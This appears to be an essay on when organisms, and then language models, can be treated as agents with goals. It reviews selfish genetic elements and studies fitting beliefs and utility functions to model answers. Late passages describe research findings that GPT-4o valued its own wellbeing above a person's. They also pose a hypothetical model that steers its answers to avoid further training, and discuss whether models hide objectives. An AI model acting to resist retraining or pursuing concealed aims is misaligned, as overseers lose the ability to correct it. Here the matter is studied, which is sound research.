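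Haig and Chris Graham proposed in 1991 that selection has acted in opposite directions on the paternal copy of a growth factor gene and the maternal copy of the gene for a receptor that destroys the growth factor. This would explain why a foetus makes both, which seems wasteful if we treat the foetus as one agent with one goal. The evidence is good but indirect, because the experiments measured body weight and not the benefits and costs in the inequality. Most people use both copies of the receptor gene, so the theory needs a further explanation for why humans differ from mice.

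Gardner uses imprinting to argue against Okasha's view, which follows Richard Dawkins, that a gene is a type that exists in many bodies at once. One animal may inherit this type from its mother and another from its father, so the type has no single parental origin. Gardner argues that if the foetus's maternal and paternal genes conflict, they must be particular pieces of DNA. Each piece can then count as an agent that "values" copies of itself in other bodies and may be altruistic towards them.

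### A chromosome that disables rival sperm

*Selfish genetic elements* are stretches of DNA that increase their own transmission at the expense of other genes, even when this harms the organism. Okasha's example is a variant of the X chromosome in the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. A male normally makes equal numbers of X-bearing sperm, which produce daughters, and Y-bearing sperm, which produce sons. In males that carry the variant, its genes disrupt the development of the Y-bearing sperm, so these males have far fewer viable sperm and father only daughters.

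The variant can spread even if its carriers have fewer offspring. Suppose a normal male fathers 100 offspring, of which 50 are daughters who inherit his X. A carrier of the variant fathers only 70, but all of them are daughters who inherit his X. The variant therefore leaves 70 copies, compared with 50 for a normal X. If it does no harm in females, it will spread as long as a carrier fathers more than half as many offspring as a normal male.

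Most of this fly's traits, such as its courtship, help it reproduce, but its failure to make Y-bearing sperm hinders reproduction. Okasha says that a biologist who treated the fly as a fully unified agent would not understand what he saw. The case also supports his doubts about treating natural selection as an agent. Selection favours the variant at every step, yet males father fewer offspring on average as the variant spreads, and a population that ran out of males would die out.

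### When theory picks out the organism

Organisms seem coherent and purposeful, although selfish genes and cancer cells could undermine them from within. Patten, Schenkel and Ågren (2023) call this the paradox of the organism in *Adaptation in the face of internal conflict*. Several biologists have tried to explain why organisms remain agents despite such conflict.

Alan Grafen gave the idea of a fitness-maximising organism a mathematical meaning by proving links between selection and optimal choice. For example, every organism does as well as its options allow if and only if there is no selection now and no possible variant would spread. When organisms differ in how well they do, the expected change in a gene's frequency depends on how closely the gene is associated with doing better.

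In 2009 Andy Gardner and Grafen asked when the same links hold for a group. They found that a group can count as a fitness-maximising agent only if there is no selection between its members, either because they are clones or because something fully suppresses competition among them. A body meets this condition as a group of cells, since nearly all its cells descend from one fertilised egg and are genetically the same. But the genes within each cell are not copies of one another, so their agreement depends on fair meiosis and on how they are related to the animal's relatives.

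When an organism's genes conflict, Grafen identifies the organism's interests with those of the largest set of genes that pass to offspring by the same rules. This works for the fruit fly, because most of its genes are not on the X chromosome. It is less convincing for the foetus, because half of its genes came from each parent, so neither set is larger.

Okasha doubts that theory can do this at all. According to Wilson, Okasha concludes that no general proof shows that selection maximises fitness, and that biologists must justify treating traits as adaptations with evidence in each case. Gardner replies that Okasha has misunderstood what the theorems are for. In his view, Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem" of 1930 identifies the organism as the agent and fitness as its goal. When relatives affect one another, the goal is inclusive fitness, which also counts effects on relatives. The theorem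 does not predict that any trait will be perfect, so a biologist can use this goal to work out the best value of a trait without believing that any real animal has reached it.

### Suppression by the rest of the genome

Another reply is that selfish genes rarely spread far. In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh compared the genome to a parliament in which the majority combines to suppress any member whose actions harm the rest. As the X variant spreads, for instance, males become scarce, so sons have more offspring on average than daughters. A gene on another chromosome that restores the production of sons will therefore spread too.

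Thomas Scott and Stuart West developed the argument mathematically in 2019. If a selfish gene distorts a trait only slightly, the organism still looks as if it is maximising fitness. If the distortion is large, selection strongly favours genes that suppress it. According to a University of Oxford account, the research began with the question of why predictions of the ratio of sons to daughters succeed so well when many sex chromosomes carry selfish genes. The researchers found that these genes are generally too small a minority to distort the ratio much.

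The parliamentary argument holds only in general. Biologists have searched for genes that suppress the driving X in *Drosophila pseudoobscura* and have not found any. Something else seems to keep it in check, perhaps competition between males' sperm, since females often mate with several males and carriers have less sperm than their rivals. The argument also applies less well to imprinting, because it relies on a majority of genes opposing a minority.

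Okasha accepts that suppression usually works, and he thinks this is why biologists can normally speak of an organism's goals. On his account, when suppression works, speaking of goals captures a real pattern that a list of each trait's functions would miss.

A third way to keep treating the organism as an agent is to redraw its boundary. One contributor to *The Paradox of the Organism*, a collection edited by the biologists J. Arvid Ågren and Manus Patten, regards selfish parts such as cancers as separate from the organism and its interests, according to a review in Publishers Weekly (2025). This works for the ant, since the fluke is plainly a different animal, but it is harder to accept for an X chromosome that the fly cannot live without. If biologists exclude every part that lowers fitness, whatever is left will have unity of purpose by definition, so they will learn nothing by finding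 it there.

### How much disunity is too much

Wilson questions how strict Okasha's condition is. Okasha's wording suggests that a single trait which evolved for some other reason would destroy an organism's unity, in which case few organisms would count as agents. But Okasha also allows minor deviations, and if unity comes in degrees, it is unclear when a biologist has to switch from talking about the organism to talking about its genes.

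In some plants, for example, genes in the mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy) stop the plant from making pollen. Plants usually pass on mitochondria through seeds rather than pollen, so these genes lose nothing when the plant stops making pollen, and they gain if it makes more seeds. Okasha says this male sterility cannot be a goal of the plant but can be thought of as a goal of these genes. Wilson asks why we shouldn't say instead that the plant tolerates what its mitochondria do.

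We can say that the plant tolerates the sterility, but that doesn't predict much. The gene-based account predicts that genes passed on only through seeds cause the sterility, and that the genes that restore the pollen are in the cell nucleus, because nuclear genes are passed on through pollen as well. Botanists have found both. In this case, treating the genes as the agents instead of the plant adds predictions, which is a better reason for doing so than a rule about how much disunity an agent can have.

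Gardner's main criticism of Okasha is that he asks how well the concept of an agent describes organisms, when the important question is whether it helps scientists form hypotheses they can test. Gardner says that all models attribute false features to the world, and that biologists who study rabbit populations use fractions of a rabbit. He thinks a white blood cell that swallows a bacterium can be described as an agent in its own right or as part of the whole body's response, and he considers both descriptions valid because they lead to the same predictions. As Gardner reads him, Okasha would allow only the first description unless the trait had an explicitly social side.

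Gardner's standard is good for choosing between models, but unity of purpose still matters. A biologist who predicts what sperm the fly will produce from what would be best for the fly will be wrong, and Okasha's condition explains why.

### Conflict in genomes and in persons

Trivers suspects that genetic conflict also divides the mind. Okasha quotes his claim that "we literally have a paternal self and a maternal self", often in conflict with each other. Haig has made a similar suggestion. The idea has some basis in biology. Spurrett notes in *Does Intragenomic conflict predict Intrapersonal Conflict?* that imprinted genes affect the size of the brain as well as the body. But he rejects the inference from conflict between genes to inconsistency in the person. He finds it more plausible that some systems in the brain serve one side's genetic interests without being small agents themselves.

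Okasha, who wrote the chapter on internal conflict in genomes and in persons for *The Paradox of the Organism*, makes a more limited comparison in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. He compares the fly and the ant to a person whose goals conflict, and the mouse that kills her pups to a person who acts against her own goal. In each case, it makes sense to say what the whole wants only if its parts work together well enough. He takes no position on whether one kind of conflict causes the other.

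The comparison is a poor guide to causes, because conflict between genes and conflict between mental processes can each occur without the other. A male fly with the driving X may choose food and mates as consistently as any other fly, since the conflict affects only his sperm. The woman who keeps no cake at home may have an appetite that conflicts with her planning even if all her genes would spread best in the same circumstances. Her taste for sugar and her ability to plan could both have evolved because they helped her ancestors reproduce, and they may conflict only now that cake is cheap.

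A biologist who stops attributing an overall goal to the fly can still say what each of its traits is for, because each trait has its own function. But Okasha thinks that if a person is disunified enough, we can't say what she believes or is trying to do at all.

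## Applying the tests to language models

A language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Companies then train it further to answer questions as a helpful assistant. It is a convenient subject for inferring beliefs and goals from behaviour, because an experimenter can ask it the same question a thousand times, each time with no memory of the last, and change one word between attempts. The answers vary because the program picks each word partly at random. But a program trained on people's writing will sound as if it has beliefs and desires whether or not it has any.

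### One belief behind sixteen answers

Suppose a model estimates that a patient has a 20 per cent chance of kidney disease. If it believes this, it should accept a bet that wins nine points if he has the disease and loses one if he doesn't. It should refuse the same bet if the win is only two points. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether models' answers fit together in this way.

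The study used 500 cases in each of three settings: patients who may have kidney disease, players in the party game Werewolf who may secretly be a werewolf, and social-science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, on a five-point scale or as a choice between five ranges. The other thirteen asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Of these, one gave no further guidance, four gave the probability at which the model should say yes, four offered a bet, and four specified how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm.

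Twelve of the decisions form matched sets. If p is the probability of the event, a bet that wins r points or loses one is worth taking when rp > 1 − p, that is, when p > 1/(r + 1). So the right decision is the same whether the threshold is one in three, the bet wins two points or loses one, or a miss is penalized twice as heavily as a false alarm.

Smolin and Wilder then suppose that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For yes-or-no question j, the probability P of a yes is given by

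log[P/(1 − P)] = αⱼ + βⱼ log[z/(1 − z)], with βⱼ > 0.

Each question has its own αⱼ and βⱼ, which are the same for every case, while z varies between cases. Because βⱼ is positive, a higher z always makes a yes more likely. Without some such restriction the test would be trivial, since one number with enough digits could encode any set of 16 answers, much as a goal can be tailored to encode an entire policy.

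For a new case, the researchers estimate z from some of the answers and use it to predict the others. In the main test, they predict the thirteen decisions from the three likelihood answers, and then the reverse. To score a prediction, they take pairs of cases that the model answered differently, such as one patient it would screen and one it wouldn't, and count how often the prediction ranks the two correctly. Guessing scores 0.5. Smolin and Wilder sum up the most capable models' scores as above 0.90, which means that fewer than one pair in ten is ranked in the wrong order. In the main test, however, the scores of highly capable models range from 0.8 to 0.95. The score measures how well a model's answers predict one another, not whether they are right, so a model that was confidently wrong about every patient could still score 1.

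The formula also predicted the most capable models' answers well when the researchers fitted it to two of the three ways of posing the decision, or two of the three settings, and tested it on the third. It did much worse for weaker models, which often said yes only at a higher probability when the decision was posed as a bet. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Adding a second hidden number made no detectable improvement.

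This is good evidence that one estimate guides many of a capable model's answers. But every prompt concerns a single decision about a yes-or-no question, and most tell the model what to aim for, so the study provides little evidence about what models want or how they behave over a long task. The prompts also ask for reasoning before the answer, so a capable model could score highly just by writing down an estimate and applying the rule in the prompt. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the model believes anything.

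### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as answers. They presented each pair in both orders and generally repeated each prompt ten times.

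They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]),

where Φ(t) is the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below t. If two outcomes each have a variance of one half and their averages are 1 apart, the model should pick the better one 84 per cent of the time. If they are 2 apart, it should do so 98 per cent of the time.

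These utilities predicted the choices of more capable models more accurately. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles among sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sets contained a cycle, compared with the quarter expected if a model chose between each pair at random. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. Some of the values are disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

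Newer models give equally consistent answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven of them, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. The dispute is about what this consistency means.

The order of the options can affect a model's answer. When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever came first. At $10,000 it took the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it took the car. They interpret "always A" as the model's way of expressing indifference, and their evidence is that utilities fit better when they average the two orders. But averaging cancels a bias towards "A" whatever its cause, so the better fit is weak evidence of indifference. The example also can't distinguish a tie from a gap in the model's preferences. To test that, as with the Fabergé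 egg and the wedding album, an experimenter would have to add a few dollars to the $3,000 and see whether the model then takes the money in both orders.

A more serious problem with the wording is that it doesn't say the rejected outcome won't happen, so a model could treat the two outcomes as pieces of news and pick the more welcome one. A reader who reran the released code spelled out both consequences in each option, so that saving one group meant the other would die. GPT-4o valued one Japanese life at about 6.2 American lives with the original wording, but at 1.7 with the new wording. The lead researcher replied that the two wordings describe different states of the world, so their utilities needn't match. He also accepted that the models have no single utility function, and said that letting them reason before they answer brings these ratios much closer to one. His reply about the wordings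 is fair, but redescribing outcomes in this way can remove any inconsistency.

Other changes of wording matter less. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions among unrelated software records. The utilities hardly changed. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) classifies most of these as changes of form, but argues that the context in which people use a model changes its preferences.

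Inconsistent answers may also have a structure that the formula treats as noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that a combination of several rankings predicts one model's repeated choices better than a single ranking does. To see how an observer could tell, suppose a model ranks three outcomes A, B, C on 70 per cent of occasions and C, B, A on the rest. It then picks A over B, B over C and A over C 70 per cent of the time each. A single utility function with equal noise on every outcome can match the first two figures, but it then predicts about 85 per cent for A over C, rather than 70.

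Exchange rates depend on how much better one outcome is than another, so a consistent ranking isn't enough to establish them. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested this kind of consistency in models' judgements about what a person would pay. Someone who would pay 5 euros for a mug and 8 for a lamp should pay 3 to swap the mug for the lamp. The researchers concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers. The models were judging other people's preferences, so this result doesn't refute Mazeika and colleagues, but it is a reason to distrust precise rates.

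### From answers to actions

Picking "A" has no consequences for a model, so Samuelson's method calls for choices that do. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), twenty models from ten companies had to carry out the tasks they chose. Their preferences were similar, and they chose the short version of a tedious task more often than the short version of a creative one. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used its fitted rankings in experiments on behaviour and reports a gap between the rankings and the behaviour. A ranking can therefore predict a model's answers to similar questions without predicting what the model does elsewhere.

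Yamin, Tang and colleagues infer a model's preferences without relying on what it says it values. They ask for its probabilities and its decision, then calculate which preferences would make that decision the best one. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred this way describe a model's later actions substantially better than the preferences it states. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes testing models with the economists' axioms, many of which come with a measure of how badly choices violate them, such as Afriat's index for purchases. It warns that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function.

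### Errors in long tasks

A model that works for hours on one problem has many chances to lose track of what it is doing. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether models that fail do so by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting erratically. They ask a model the same thing many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always says 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance. A model that says 6 half the time and 14 the other half has no bias and a variance of 16. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as the share of error that comes from variance, so the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1.

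They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025 and since overtaken, on multiple-choice questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this result. The researchers therefore also compared attempts at the same question or repair. Variance still made up a larger share of the error in longer attempts, although these were about as successful as the shorter ones.

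Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained networks to imitate a procedure that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues expect advanced systems' failures at complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They also found that averaging several answers reduces variance, but a system acting in the world often can't go back and try again.

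RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that this measure isn't what people ordinarily mean by incoherence, and that the experiments don't justify conclusions about future systems. A simple example supports his first point. If a model has a squared bias of 16 and a variance of 4, its error-incoherence is 0.2. If further training cuts the squared bias to 1 without changing the variance, error-incoherence rises to 0.8, although the model is no more erratic and its total error has fallen from 20 to 5. When a critic gave the example of a model with a tiny bias and a much larger variance, Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, replied that this would be a much better position to be in. He expects simple measurements of this kind to predict the behaviour of very capable systems better than thought experiments do.

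Two other critiques question what the experiments measure. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that a plausible hypothesis unrelated to the models would predict the same results. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main observation but argues that "incoherence" covers at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

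Neither bias nor variance reliably shows whether a system has a goal. A model that always gives the same wrong date has a bias, but the error need not serve any purpose. Variation in behaviour can be a sign of a goal, as when Dennett's mouse takes a fifth step because someone has moved the bar. Hägele and colleagues measure results against a target they chose, so a model that pursued another outcome by several means might look erratic. They chose tasks for which they thought training had rewarded roughly the right thing, and they worry that consistent errors would dominate if it had not. Their results are therefore informative about how models fail at tasks like these, but are weak evidence against a hidden objective.

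### Goals, characters or neither

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman give an interpretationist account of models in *What does ChatGPT want?* (2025). Smolin and Wilder quote their criterion, which is successful prediction, like Dennett's. On this view, the 16-prompt results are evidence that models have beliefs. For a model to have a desire, a preference ranking would have to predict what it does when its choices have consequences, under any reasonable wording. The case for a desire would be stronger if the model found another route when an experimenter blocked the usual one. The gap between fitted utilities and behaviour is evidence against desires. At present, there is better evidence that models have beliefs in this sense than that they have desires.

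Some philosophers appeal to other kinds of evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider a model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act, and argue that models satisfy key conditions set by several theories of representation. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss the view that a model, like a printing press, only passes on what people have written. They think this view can explain how a new sentence gets its meaning, but has trouble explaining how a model can use a new name for a new thing.

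Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, suggests instead that a model plays characters. On his view, when a chatbot says it wants to help, it is speaking as a helpful assistant, and the network behind it needn't want anything. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) similarly treats conversation with a chatbot as a kind of make-believe. If this is right, giving a model a different character should change its goals but leave its knowledge largely intact. Mazeika and colleagues did something similar by having a model answer as various American politicians. The utilities it gave as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those it gave as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with those it gave as Donald Trump.

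An aim that persisted across every character the model played would count against this view, especially if the characters had reason to oppose it. For instance, the model might steer its answers towards avoiding further training whether it was playing Sanders or Trump. Stable preferences in the default assistant don't settle the matter, because the assistant may be a character too.

On a deflationary reading, talk of goals adds nothing to an explanation of the mechanism. A goal may still be the shorter description, as it was for the Go-playing network. But a sceptic can offer a short rule too, such as "the model writes what people usually write in this context". To test that rule, an experimenter would need situations where the usual reply differs from the one that serves the supposed goal. The rule fails if the model repeatedly finds unusual replies that serve the goal, but if the model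 gives the usual reply, the goal adds nothing to the rule.

Other sceptics wouldn't accept such a result as decisive. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that models can't plausibly have the right kind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) compares hearing a mind in fluent text to seeing a face in a cloud. It argues that even a perfectly consistent conversation doesn't show that a model has the mental states people attribute to it, since better performance may only strengthen the illusion. This is a useful warning about first impressions, but if no behaviour could count as evidence, the disagreement is about what a mind is and no longer about what models do. It also isn't enough to point out that a mechanism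 produces a model's words, since neural mechanisms produce ours too, as Frankish (2024) observes in *What are large language models doing*.

### Network, conversation or character

An observer who attributes a belief or goal to a model must also decide what has it. One network can hold thousands of conversations at once and play a different character in each. Smolin and Wilder tested how far beliefs differ between conversations. They had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases in every setting, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Answers that followed one piece still helped predict answers that followed another, though usually less well. So some of what a model believes seems to belong to the network, and some to the conversation.

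Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds give another example in *Role play with large language models* (2023). A model playing twenty questions says it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. If the experimenter asks it to reveal the object, then rewinds the conversation and asks again, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. The model had apparently not settled on an object when it said it had thought of one.

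The practical solution is to attribute a belief or preference to the unit whose behaviour it continues to predict well. General knowledge carries over from one conversation to the next, so it makes sense to attribute it to the network. An estimate that depends on earlier reasoning belongs to the conversation, and political preferences that change when the character changes from Sanders to Trump belong to the character.

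The choice of unit also affects what a preference would show about a model's welfare. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Even if that ranking predicted everything GPT-4o did, it wouldn't show that GPT-4o feels anything, since, as Freire and colleagues point out, having agency doesn't imply having experiences or welfare. It is also unclear whose wellbeing the model was ranking. The reader who reran the code tried a smaller version of this experiment on GPT-4o-mini. The model valued extra years of healthy life much more for "you" than for "you" described as an AI assistant, so it may have been answering as a person would.
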